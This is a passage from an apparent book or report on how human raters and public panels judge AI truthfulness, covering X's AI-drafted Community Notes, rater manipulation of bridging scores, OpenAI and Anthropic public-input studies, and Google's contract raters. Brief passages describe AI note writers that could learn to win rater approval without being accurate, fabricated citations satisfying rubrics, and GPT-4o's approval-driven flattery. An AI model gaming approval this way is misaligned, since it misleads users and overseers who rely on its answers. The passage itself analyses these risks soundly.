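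In February 2026 X introduced "collaborative notes". Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then revise it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% concerned whether the post needed a note. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions about sources but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgment. Later versions got higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts.

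Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes were shown. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, and the typical collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, so at least half had almost no chance of being shown, however good they were. Each version also has to collect new ratings, and only 41% of those who rated the first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward. This would help notes with small edits, but X would have to be careful when a revision changes the main claim, because people would be counted as supporting something they hadn't read.

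Li and Bakker have published with X's Community Notes team, as have De and his colleague Martin Saveski. These researchers are not on X's payroll, but they have worked with its staff, so their studies are not fully independent of the company. The studies' data are public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

### Helpful notes and true notes

The best evidence that notes are accurate predates the AI writers. In a 2024 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99%. Vaccines also have many authoritative sources, so the result may not apply to notes about a video from a war zone.

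The three studies of AI notes measured whether raters approved of the notes, not whether the notes were accurate. In Li and Bakker's study, when raters criticised a note, they called it incorrect in 24.0% of cases if an AI wrote it and 22.6% if a person did, a difference that could easily be chance. AI notes got more credit for good sources and fewer complaints about bias. Their higher ratings therefore seem to reflect sourcing and tone, and don't show that AI notes contain fewer errors.

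Raters were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed. R Street Institute gives the example of a note that correctly said a public figure was at a conference in Germany, although the post was about what people had discussed there. An accurate but pointless note won't misinform anyone, but it takes up volunteers' time. Nathan Young, an outside developer, announced the early success of his AI note writer in *World's First AI Community Note*. R Street Institute reports that his first version produced too many poor notes and improved after he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric.

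Raters have stopped some plain falsehoods. In late 2025 one AI writer claimed that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, apparently without accounting for his second term, and volunteers voted against the note. But contributors can see drafts before raters reach a verdict, and screenshots can spread those drafts further. In October 2025 an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a note wrongly claiming that MSNBC's new video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but Senator Ted Cruz posted about it, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that the account had published more notes since the start of September than any other contributor.

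Bridging doesn't protect against a mistake that both sides make. If left-wing and right-wing raters check a note about Arizona's signature deadline against the same outdated news report, both may approve it even if it states the old rule. Their agreement is good evidence that the note isn't partisan, but weaker evidence that it is true.

### Where the facts come from

Volunteers often rely on professionals to establish the facts. According to Miller and colleagues, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) found that notes about previously documented false stories were twice as likely to cite fact-checking organisations.

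AI writers may depend even more than human writers on professional journalism. In Li and Bakker's sample, 7.7% of the AI notes cited the news agency Reuters and 3.9% cited the fact-checking site Snopes, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% of human notes. People more often cited posts on X. A few cited Grok, so they may have been passing on an AI's answer.

A platform that replaces its fact-checking partners with volunteers may therefore weaken the sources that the volunteers use. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) asked professional fact-checkers about this. They considered volunteers a useful complement that adds wider coverage and quick context, but worried about bias, uneven quality and slow publication. They also wanted people to review AI-written notes for factual errors. Fact-checkers have an interest in concluding that the public still needs them, but the citations in the notes support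 that conclusion.

### Effects on false posts

Miller and colleagues cite two estimates of how notes affect the posts they appear on. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Both teams first reported these results before AI wrote a large share of notes. The estimates cover posts that received a visible note, so they don't measure how much Community Notes reduces misinformation on X as a whole.

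Much of a note's benefit depends on how soon it appears. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts when the note arrives, cutting the rest by 46% prevents only about 9% of the total. R Street Institute found that, among notes that got a verdict, the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, counting from when the note was written, so the post may be much older by then. X began testing a new way of scoring notes in November 2025, after public criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

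### Training AI on the volunteers' ratings

The Community Writer learns from volunteers' ratings at several stages. It uses a general version of Grok and a specialised one, CN Grok, which SpaceXAI has trained on what people found helpful. Each can produce up to three drafts. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each, and another customised model predicts whether raters would approve it. A further filter compares the draft with the last 100 notes that raters approved and 100 that they rejected or the writer deleted.

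This resembles the thumbs-up training that OpenAI used for GPT-4o, but with a better signal. A note that flatters one political camp gains little if the other camp dislikes it, so the training does less to encourage partisan flattery in CN Grok.

It could still learn other ways to win approval without being right, such as linking to a famous newspaper's article that doesn't support the claim. The Community Writer has one safeguard against this, a model that compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages when the post has pictures or video. If the note claims that a photo comes from an earlier event, one of the pages must contain exactly that photo. SpaceXAI could also pay specialists to check a random sample of approved notes each month. It would have to keep their verdicts out of training, or the model might learn to win the specialists' approval in the same way.

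Training on approval also affects which falsehoods get attention. Before writing a note, the Community Writer predicts whether the post will get an approved one, and on the longest list it drops 83% of posts as a result. It drops about a quarter of the posts on that list for which a person wrote a note that raters approved. Some dropped posts are ones that few people see. But a model that learns to avoid likely failures could also learn to avoid subjects on which raters seldom agree, even when a correction would be valuable.

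### Notes that never get a verdict

Most notes have not received a verdict. R Street Institute found that 71.5% of AI-written notes and 79.5% of human-written notes were still pending. In June 2026, 54% of pending notes had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had enough ratings, but too little agreement among raters for a verdict.

The R Street Institute estimates that raters would approve about 6,200 of 7,040 neglected AI notes if they got to them. This assumes the neglected notes are as good as those that got a verdict. They may be worse, because volunteers can ignore a note they find useless instead of rating it.

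More ratings won't help where the two sides disagree. Suppose a post claims that Pennsylvania counties must reject undated mail ballots, and a note correctly cites the appeals court's ruling. If 90% of left-leaning raters and 10% of right-leaning raters like the note, it gets the same intercept as note A in the example above, and so would a false note with the same pattern of support. X also blocks notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, even if most raters like them.

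The lack of visible notes matters most during elections. In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 283 misleading posts about the US elections and found that 74% had no visible note. AI writers may help a little. In the R Street Institute's data, 15.8% of AI-written notes on politics appeared, compared with 5.7% of human-written ones, though the AI writers may have picked easier posts.

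A platform could publish more notes on divisive subjects by lowering the threshold, but more of them would then be partisan. For a question with an official answer, such as a ballot rule, linking to the election office without waiting for a vote would make more sense. The platform would then hold some of the power that Community Notes was meant to give its users.

### Raters who work together

A minority of raters can suppress a note. In the earlier example, 65% of each camp liked note B. If the camps are equal in size and a quarter of the second camp (one eighth of all raters) agrees to mark the note unhelpful whatever it says, approval in that camp falls to about 49%. The note's intercept then drops by about half, from 0.15 to 0.07.

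*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters and notes and found that it suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes. How often this happens on X depends on how closely real raters resemble the simulated ones. X publishes its code and pseudonymous ratings, so outsiders can look for accounts that always vote together. But people who sincerely agree will also vote together, and the data don't show what raters said to one another in private.

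A small group can have a large influence without coordinating. De and colleagues found that people who rated collaborative notes had made an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for those who rated other notes. They also tended to have more extreme political positions. Suggestions from strong partisans improved the notes less than suggestions from others.

The formula adjusts for raters' viewpoints, then gives every rater equal influence over a note's score. Researchers have proposed giving more weight to people whose ratings depend more on a note's quality and less on its politics. As with other ways of weighting judges by competence, this is difficult because there is no answer key, so the programme would have to estimate quality from the ratings themselves.

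### Community notes on other platforms

Meta ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States and began testing community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025. TikTok introduced its own version, Footnotes, the same year, and YouTube had announced a test of viewers' notes in 2024. In September 2026, Miller and colleagues listed all three companies as having adopted similar approaches.

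The results from X may not apply to these platforms. Bridging relies on past disagreements between raters to infer their viewpoints, and a new programme has few past ratings to learn from. The main division among users may also differ between countries. For example, a note about a religious dispute could win support from both left and right while everyone of the minority religion rejects it.

*Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommends that platforms make their data accessible to researchers. It explains that X's open code and free access to notes and ratings made its own analysis possible. Li and Bakker, R Street Institute, and De and colleagues also relied on this openness. If another platform let AI write notes but kept the ratings secret, outsiders could read the published notes but couldn't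 tell which ones volunteers had rejected or whether a few accounts had decided the result.

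## Surveys and citizens' panels on how models should handle truth

The volunteers who rate Community Notes chose to take part, and they can't change X's rules for counting their ratings. Some AI companies have instead recruited about a thousand people at a time and asked them how a model should behave. Such an exercise can help set a standard of truthfulness. For example, a panel could say whether a chatbot should mention that courts keep changing Pennsylvania's rule on undated ballots, or give a short answer with a link to the county's website. The panel can't establish whether a particular answer is accurate.

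Questions about standards easily turn into questions about facts. People asked whether a chatbot should treat a link between vaccines and autism as an open question will answer partly according to whether they believe in the link. An organiser could instead ask about the standard without naming a claim. For example, if nearly all good studies find no effect, should the chatbot say so flatly or add that some people disagree? Specialists would then work out which claims the rule covers. Participants may dislike some of the results, so the organiser should show them a few and let them revise the rule.

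### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In February 2025 OpenAI mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It said the studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives but had already influenced its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, gives a fuller account.

The August study had roughly 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Spec. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer might be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their choices, scored a list of criteria and wrote criteria of their own.

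OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, including when to express uncertainty, and on fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, a random ranking would agree with people half the time. OpenAI had also previously trained the ranker with data related to human preferences, which it concedes probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. Where the Spec is vague, the ranker may have favored answers people tend to like, which would make the Spec look more popular than it is.

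Staff who know what the Spec is supposed to mean could have checked this. OpenAI points out that these staff couldn't produce the hundreds of thousands of rankings the study needed. But by judging a random sample of 400 comparisons without seeing the crowd's choices, they could have estimated the true rate of agreement to within about four percentage points.

The result on honesty is encouraging, given that voters on Chatbot Arena tended to reject answers that admitted uncertainty, but the tasks were different. OpenAI picked prompts on which reasonable people might disagree and asked participants for their reasons. The same people might find a cautious answer irritating if they had asked for a ballot deadline.

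### From rankings to rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested edits and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read every response in a study with a million participants.

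OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the rankings couldn't reveal. For example, someone who ranks four answers to one political question probably isn't thinking about a campaign that sends a million personalised messages. OpenAI was also less willing to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. Participants have no vote on the final text. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version.

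LLMBase, a website that summarises AI news, lists one change that OpenAI adopted and two proposals that it didn't. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the rules that applied two months later.

| Participants' preference | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 | Rule in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Adopted as a clarification | Allowed for any topic, politician or party |
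| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected because of the risk of mass targeting | Still forbidden |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | Still forbidden outside contexts such as art and science |

The change OpenAI adopted was small. The earlier wording, reproduced in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), already allowed general persuasive political content, and the new wording clarified that this applied to every political subject. OpenAI had sound reasons to be cautious about tailored persuasion, but the public had the most influence where it asked for something close to the existing rule.

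OpenAI admits several limitations, including the small sample, the choice of prompts and the fact that participants judged each behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another. It also never showed participants the proposals it had drawn from their answers, although doing so would have been easy. Someone who ranked a blunt answer first may have liked its brevity, and would have been surprised to be counted as a supporter of bluntness.

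### If the public wants pseudoscience treated gently

Participants may have found the Spec too soft on pseudoscience. In one example in the October Spec, a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. The approved answer provides the paragraph and refers to the findings of major medical bodies, while a refusal counts as a violation. If this example came from the study, participants probably wanted the model to criticise pseudoscience more freely.

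Suppose most people in a country ask for chatbots to be gentler about homeopathy. If they mean that a chatbot shouldn't mock people who use it, the developer should agree, because politeness doesn't make an answer less accurate. If they mean that a chatbot shouldn't volunteer criticism when a user only wants to know where a remedy was invented, that is also reasonable for the public to decide.

But participants may mean that a parent who asks whether homeopathy will treat a child's ear infection shouldn't be told that good trials have found no benefit beyond placebo. Leaving this out would mislead the parent, and the child could go without treatment. The developer should refuse to omit it, even if a large majority wants the omission, because the people who voted for it can't consent on behalf of a parent who relies on the answer. The developer should also publish its reasons for refusing.

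The developer also needs to be careful about what it calls pseudoscience. Under official guidelines in England, for example, doctors should consider acupuncture for one kind of chronic pain but should not offer it for low back pain. A chatbot would be wrong to dismiss acupuncture altogether or to recommend it for everything. Specialists should therefore assess particular claims instead of listing whole practices as pseudoscience.

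OpenAI's rules make truthfulness and objectivity defaults that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. A believer in homeopathy can ask for the strongest case in its favour and will know that the answer is one-sided, while everyone else still gets the default. This makes it less important to find a single tone that suits everybody, but it doesn't protect someone who sees a screenshot of the answer without the request.

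### The second round

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published a follow-up, *CoVal*, on OpenAI's alignment blog. They used the criteria that the original participants had written and rated from −10, for something the model should avoid, to +10, for something it should do. After removing unclear or irrelevant material, they had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. One wrote that the answer should stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming. A public exercise can supply this kind of standard because it defines when a model should take a position without defining what the evidence shows.

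Combining the criteria into a score requires a decision about how much each one should count. If $m_i$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of the criterion and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, the full score is

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i\,\bar r_i\,n_i^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

The fourth root gives only a little more weight to criteria that many people rated. When a participant added a criterion, no one else rated it. So a criterion that one person wrote and rated +10 would count as much as one that 16 people rated +5 on average. Training a model on this score would give a lot of influence to people who write many criteria and feel strongly about them.

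Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt. These are supposed to be compatible, but some of them are in tension. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", one criterion is that the model should avoid expressing personal opinions, and another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would support both, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs would be unlikely to consider the second one neutral.

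To test the scores, the researchers brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. Both groups ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. Averaging removes some of the differences between individuals, so a rubric can describe a crowd's overall preferences fairly well but predict any one member's poorly.

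This round produced a public dataset but no changes to the Spec. Hitzig and colleagues present the score mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, and warn that a model trained to maximise it could learn to satisfy the criteria superficially. For example, a rubric might reward an answer for citing studies of basic income even if the studies don't exist, so someone would have to verify the citations separately.

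### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models with the help of a constitution, a list of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a new one. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

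Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, then looks for statements with support in every group. If $A_g$ of the $N_g$ people in group $g$ who voted on a statement agreed with it, the statement's score is

$$\prod_g \frac{A_g+1}{N_g+2}$$

With two large groups, a statement supported by 90% of one group and 10% of the other scores about 0.09, while one supported by 65% of each scores about 0.42. Like other forms of bridging, this scoring leaves out principles that divide people, even though a model still has to respond in some way when those subjects come up.

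Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public agreed with parts of the company's own constitution and differed on others. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. One of its principles favours answers that give balanced and objective information reflecting all sides. That works well for a question about the minimum wage, but an answer that reflects all sides equally on whether the Moon landings happened is not objective. The principle doesn't specify whether balance or objectivity matters more.

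Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own. The project's paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), describes the public model as, to its authors' knowledge, the first language model trained on collectively sourced public input. The two models performed about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the public model showed less social bias. The similar scores suggest that public principles needn't make a model less accurate, but they don't show whether the public model handled contested claims better.

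The experiment had a small but definite effect on Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The model's constitution included a principle from the public exercise about respecting the rights of disabled people, though Anthropic chose which principle to take. Few other consultations of this kind have produced a sentence that a developer used in training a released model.

### Panels that discuss before they answer

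Participants in the OpenAI and Anthropic exercises gave their views without discussing them with one another. Meta's 2023 Community Forum, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, used deliberative polling. In this method, people answer a questionnaire, read a briefing, discuss the issues in small groups, put questions to experts and then answer the questionnaire again. The organisers can see how opinions changed, but not whether the briefing, the experts or the other participants changed them.

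Meta's forum had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities thought it acceptable for chatbots to remember past conversations or behave like humans, provided that users knew about it. Disclosing human-like behavior is relevant to truthfulness because a chatbot that seems human can mislead people without making a false statement. But support for disclosure leaves open how developers should do it. A single notice when someone opens an account would technically inform users, but most would forget it. Meta chose the forum's subject and decided what to do with the results.

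Stanford has since organised a forum with several companies, including Meta and Cohere, about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Involving several companies reduces any one company's influence over the questions, but it doesn't remove interests they all share, such as keeping expensive obligations off the agenda.

In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, inviting people to discuss AI and the integrity of online information. It selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online in groups of about ten. One of their concerns was fraudulent advertising, including fake videos of celebrities recommending investments.

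Four months later, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that included measures participants had supported, such as requiring large platforms to verify who pays for an advertisement. The assembly came closer than the company exercises to producing a binding rule. Still, scams were already very unpopular, and the government might have passed a similar law anyway. The question was also easier than most questions about truthfulness, because hardly anyone defends an advertiser's right to impersonate a celebrity. People disagree much more about how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

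### Communities that write the tests

The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the Anthropic project as one of several experiments called Alignment Assemblies. The organisation has since moved from single events to the Global Dialogues, surveys in which it asks roughly a thousand people in dozens of countries about AI every few months. In 2025 the organisation reported that people tended to trust their chatbots more than their elected representatives, and had much less trust in the companies that make the chatbots.

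Survey findings that people trust chatbots are a reason to care about accuracy, because people who trust a chatbot are less likely to check its answers, but they are not evidence that the trust is justified. Regular surveys are more useful than a single one because they can show whether people become more wary after a well-publicised failure, such as the GPT-4o update. Organisers would need to ask the same question and recruit people in the same way each time, or a change in the sample could look like a change of opinion.

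In 2025 the project also opened Weval, a public website where groups can write their own tests for models. A group supplies a prompt and lists what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and a language model grades the answers. The method resembles HealthBench's, but a farmers' or tenants' organisation can use it without waiting for a company to take an interest.

Who writes a test matters as much here as it did for the specialists' benchmarks. A tenants' group will know which questions its members ask and which answers have got them into trouble, but it may be wrong about what the law requires. The group could write the prompts and describe the consequences of a bad answer, then ask a housing lawyer to check the factual criteria. The test would then include local knowledge that a company lacks and an answer key that the company couldn't easily dismiss.

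### How many people are enough

If organisers choose $n$ people at random and a share $p$ of them supports a rule, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly divided. A small sample may also miss a minority completely. If $n$ people are chosen at random, the chance that none of them belongs to a group making up 2% of the population is $0.98^n$.

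| People chosen at random | Margin of error when opinion is evenly divided | Chance of including nobody from a 2% group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3 points | Almost zero |
| 300 | ±6 points | 0.2% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 13% |
| 30 | ±18 points | 55% |

Even a large survey can include few people from each country. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of around 37 in each of the other 18 countries. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ±16 points, so OpenAI couldn't reliably tell whether, say, Kenyans and Indians wanted different things.

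Discussion reduces the effective size of a sample because it makes people's answers more alike. By the formula for correlated experts, if answers within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.1, each group counts as about 5.3 independent people. Taiwan's 450 participants would then count as about 237, and the margin of error would grow from ±4.6 points to ±6.4. More considered opinions may justify some loss of precision.

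Larger samples can't correct for who agrees to take part. Suppose 40% of people want chatbots to criticise pseudoscience bluntly, and these people are twice as likely as everyone else to accept an invitation. Their share of the respondents will be

$$\frac{0.4\times 2}{0.4\times 2+0.6\times 1}\approx 57\%$$

With a million respondents, the organisers would get 57% very precisely and would wrongly report that a majority wanted bluntness. Adjusting for age or income helps only as far as these predict people's views on the question. Taiwan's assembly has the same problem despite its random text messages, because people who answer a government message about AI may be unusually interested in AI or trusting of the government.

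A language requirement has a similar effect. OpenAI's study excluded everyone who couldn't read English, and recruiting more English readers would not have fixed that. People who use chatbots in other languages may have more reason to want clear warnings about uncertainty, since the answers they get can be less accurate. An organiser could translate the prompts and recruit extra people from each language group, then weight the results to match the population.

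### Standing citizens' bodies

Most of these exercises ended when the organisers published a report. Some political theorists want something more permanent. Hélène Landemore argued in *Open Democracy* (2020) that citizens chosen by lot should have real power to make laws, and she takes the case further in *Politics Without Politicians* (2026). Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister during its assembly, has promoted alignment assemblies as a regular way for the public to steer AI. Unlike a panel that meets for one weekend, a standing body could revisit a rule after seeing how models apply it.

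Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a citizens' council of 24 people that chooses subjects for separate panels drawn by lot. The panels discuss the subjects and make recommendations, which the regional parliament has to debate. If it rejects them, it must give reasons. A similar council for an AI company could choose which prompts to show participants and ask the company for a written answer to each proposal.

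That would deal with one of the main objections to existing exercises, that the organisers frame the questions, which can limit the findings even when the sample is well chosen. Participants in OpenAI's study could only react to the prompts and answers the company had selected. They could say which of four replies about vaccines was best, but had no obvious way to ask why the chatbot was answering medical questions without a doctor's supervision.

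Briefing is harder to make fair. The people who know most about language models often work for the companies that sell them or for organisations that campaign against them, and some members of the French climate convention felt that experts were steering them. Organisers could test for steering by having a developer brief half of the groups and a critic brief the other half. If the two halves reached similar conclusions, the choice of expert probably didn't matter much. If they disagreed widely, the organisers should publish both results instead of averaging them. A standing council would learn to question experts more confidently, but after a few years its members might come to think like the experts, as some AIDS activists did. Short terms would limit this, but members would have less experience.

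People also have little reason to give up many evenings to a citizens' panel that a company can ignore. Developers could promise to follow the panel's decisions on standards, such as whether a chatbot must mention that a voting rule is being challenged in court, while official sources and specialists would still determine what the rule is. But a developer could avoid an unwelcome decision by calling it a technical question, so somebody outside the company would have to decide which questions belong to the panel.

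## Case studies: experts, paid raters and volunteer editors at work

A citizens' panel can ask a developer to meet a standard, but people still have to judge thousands of answers against it. How well they do this depends on their working conditions, such as how much time they have for each answer and whether anyone acts on what they report. Researchers and reporters have described several of these workplaces in detail.

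### A teaching chatbot at a university

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at a private American university built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Szymanski joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 and observed its work for 70.8 hours. The team had three developers, and the domain experts were consultants from the university's teaching centre, who normally advise lecturers in private.

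The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but recording would have changed what lecturers were willing to discuss. They then staged four consultations, which produced too little usable text. Finally they built a simulator in which a model played a lecturer with a problem, and paid 18 experts by the hour to type replies to it, which produced more than 130 example dialogues.

That was still too few dialogues to train on, so the team had a model write 1,000 more in the same style. Nobody had time to check these directly, so the developers only looked at how the chatbot performed after training on them. There were seven or eight synthetic dialogues for every one with an expert, so a piece of bad advice that the model introduced could have appeared many times in the training data.

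The team also needed criteria for judging the chatbot's answers. The developers drafted some from online guides to good practice but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops with two experts each, about nine hours of expert time in total. A second model, the automatic judge, would use the finished criteria to score answers.

The experts found the task confusing because they knew what they wanted from the chatbot, but were asked to improve the instructions another model would use to judge it. One expert asked to see the criteria in advance next time, to have time to connect them to real consultations. When the judging model's scores differed from their own, the experts made small changes to the wording of the criteria, but they couldn't rerun the model to see whether the changes helped.

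Experts were also supposed to rate the chatbot's conversations, but this was so tedious that the developers did it instead, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. They adjusted the automatic judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones, but changing another part of the prompt could still shift its scores. If a criterion gave nearly perfect scores, they considered it unimportant and tried another.

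Dropping a criterion that doesn't distinguish between two models makes sense when the aim is to compare them, but it is riskier when the aim is to check accuracy. Suppose both models currently describe university policies correctly, so the criterion about policies is dropped. The next round of training could then introduce errors that nobody is checking for.

The developers could probably spot an obviously bad answer, but it is less clear whether they could spot plausible but mistaken teaching advice. The team could have tested this by having experts and developers separately rate the same fifty conversations. Even that would have taken some patience, since one expert got through only two or three simulated conversations at a time before the problems began to repeat, and chose the more interesting ones to stay engaged. If many experts choose conversations this way, the examples will contain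 too few of the routine questions that users ask most.

The same expert said that the simulator was trying to take their job while they gave it all their "tips and tricks". The experts had agreed to help partly because they trusted the university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that state how a developer will use experts' contributions, and perhaps licences that limit reuse. Such licences would be hard to enforce, because nobody can easily remove one consultant's advice from a trained model.

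In this project the experts could revise the criteria but couldn't veto the chatbot's answers. The university paid for their time. The study didn't measure how accurate the finished chatbot was, and a study of one team can't show how common these shortcuts are. But developers and models still made most of the judgments, even though the team valued its experts and worked at the same institution.

### Google's raters

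Google's products are much larger, and most of the people who rate them work for other companies. Bloomberg, as quoted by OSnews, reported that in 2023 contract workers without specific expertise assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, sometimes with only three minutes for each. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that some earned as little as $14 an hour.

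Raters of Google's Gemini models at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, could at first skip questions for which they lacked critical expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that, under new instructions in December 2024, they could no longer skip prompts because they required specialised knowledge. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it had harmful content that required a special consent form.

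Google replied that raters also comment on style and format, for which they don't need to know the subject. It said that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work. The first point is reasonable for style and format, since a lawyer can tell whether a medical answer is badly laid out. The new rule might do little harm if Google ignored the factual score whenever a rater admitted not knowing the subject, but Google didn't say in its statement whether it did this.

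Workers' accounts suggest that the task often went beyond layout. In September 2025 *The Guardian* published interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. Casilli (2025) reposted them in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One worker said he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he knew nothing about either. Another, a professional writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer and imagined a newly diagnosed patient reading them.

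Many of these workers are highly educated, but they aren't experts on every subject they come across at work. Most of the early recruits were teachers, and The Christian Science Monitor interviewed a former Gemini worker with a doctorate in English.

One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 for a task that involved reading, fact-checking and rating answers of about 500 words each. If a task had two such answers, reading them would take about four minutes, leaving eleven for checking. If each answer made ten factual claims, the rater would have about half a minute to check each one.

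When raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, and one worker said that the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing the verdict. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, says that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway such groups. This can make a system look better than it is. Suppose two independent raters are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. They would agree on 52% of questions. If the more forceful rater then wins every argument, recorded agreement rises to 100% while accuracy stays at 60%. Google or its contractor could avoid this by keeping the original verdicts and giving disputed answers to a third person who knows the subject.

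Google says ratings don't directly change its models, but this is only partly reassuring. If raters approve of plausible errors, their ratings could still make a less accurate version look like an improvement, as users' approval did for GPT-4o.

Raters had little power to change these conditions. In February 2025 a union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise. The union alleged that GlobalLogic had banned discussion of wages on its internal forums and fired a worker, Ricardo Levario, for raising the subject (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Google said that Hitachi employed the workers and was responsible for their conditions. In April, GlobalLogic's workers published a letter demanding fairer pay (The Nation, 2025). By September, the firm had dismissed more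 than 200 contract workers within two months, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

The dismissals matter for accuracy because experienced raters know where the guidelines fail. The remaining raters may also hesitate to complain when deadlines leave them too little time to check an answer.

A legal case about another contractor could give some workers a say, though the ruling doesn't cover GlobalLogic's raters. In April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google was a joint employer of writers and analysts hired through Accenture, and ordered it to bargain with their union. The group's work had included improving answers in Google's search engine and chatbot, according to Fortune (2023). SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that Google planned to appeal on the grounds that it doesn't control the workers'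 employment terms. Google and the union have since filed rival petitions in different appeals courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026).

Ten people who chose to talk to a newspaper may be unhappier than their colleagues, and interviews can't show how often raters approved a false answer. The evidence that Google limited when raters could skip tasks is stronger, because reporters saw the written instructions and Google defended them.

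### Specialists by the hour

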